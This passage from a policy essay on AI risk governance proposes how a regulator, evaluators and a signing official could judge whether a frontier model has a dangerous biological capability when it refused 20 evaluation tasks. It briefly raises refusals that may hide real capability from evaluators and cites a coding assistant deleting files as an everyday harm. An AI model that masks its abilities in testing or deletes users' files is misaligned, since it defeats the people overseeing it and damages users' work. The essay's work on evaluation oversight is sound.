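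Licensed verifiers would have a similar problem. If one verifier counted refusals as successes and another counted them as failures, the model would pass with one and fail with the other. A developer free to choose would hire the verifier that passed it. A standards committee that allowed both rules would also leave the decision to the developer, who could then cite an official document to support it.

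The legislature is surprisingly well suited to this decision, provided it acts in advance. It will not vote on how to score 20 refused tasks, but it could pass a law under which unclear results count against the developer. The model would then score 75%, and the experts' disagreement would no longer affect the verdict. A citizens' panel could sensibly recommend such a default, since the panel needs no knowledge of virology to decide whom unclear results should count against.

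### Dividing the decision

These bodies are good at different parts of the work, so one could divide it among them. A public body would set the acceptable level of risk, the developer would argue that its model stays within that level, evaluators would report their findings, including any dissents, and a named official would decide.

The public body would most naturally be a regulator acting under a law, which would publish a draft and answer a citizens' panel before deciding. It could, for example, require developers to treat a model as dangerous if there is more than a 5% chance that it has a specified dangerous ability. That threshold implies that a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

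The five experts' scoring rules partly reflected how cautious they wanted to be, which the 5% limit already settles. They can instead estimate the chance that the model could complete at least 15 of the 20 tasks it refused, the number it would need to reach 70%. If three experts say 20% and two say 8%, they all agree that the chance is above the limit. If the two say 2%, the experts still disagree, but now about what the model can do, and a further test might resolve that.

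The official would read all five estimates with the reasons for them. The average of 20%, 20%, 20%, 2% and 2% is 12.8%, but the official shouldn't rely on that figure alone, since one of the two groups may be badly wrong. It would be better to hold the release until the developer had trained and tested a version that doesn't refuse. If the official sided with the two experts instead, he or she would have to explain why in the signed decision. Anyone who thought the official had misjudged the evidence could appeal the decision, while anyone who thought 5% was too high would complain to the public body.

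The experts' percentages are guesses, but guessing whether a model could do 15 tasks is much easier than guessing the chance that it will cause an epidemic. The public body would have had to make the harder guess when it decided which ability to treat as dangerous. It might be wrong, but it would have published its reasoning for others to correct.

Dividing the decision can also leave some choices that nobody takes responsibility for. The public body might think that scoring refusals is a technical matter for the evaluators, while the evaluators think it is a matter of policy. To avoid this problem of many hands, a firm rule should assign any choice the public body hasn't made to the official, who must list it in the decision. The public body can then confirm or change it before the next model arrives.

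Political pressure is the most serious objection to giving any official this role, and a divided design reduces that pressure without removing it. A government that wants a powerful model for its own army may press the official to approve it. With a published limit and five signed estimates on file, an official who gave in would at least have to break the rule publicly.

The full procedure would be too burdensome for everyday harms, such as a coding assistant deleting files, so developers could keep choosing the standard for those. For severe risks, the workload should be manageable because there are about five frontier developers. The official's review, like outside challenges, could come after release only if the company can still withdraw the model.

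Of the three American bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this design, because the government would set the standards, its own evaluators would test the models, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. It would still need a rule for recording the evaluators' disagreements. The EU already requires developers to argue that their risks are acceptable, but it has no public limit against which to judge the argument. The Commission could begin with a single limit for biological weapons, a risk that every signatory to the Code's safety chapter must already assess.
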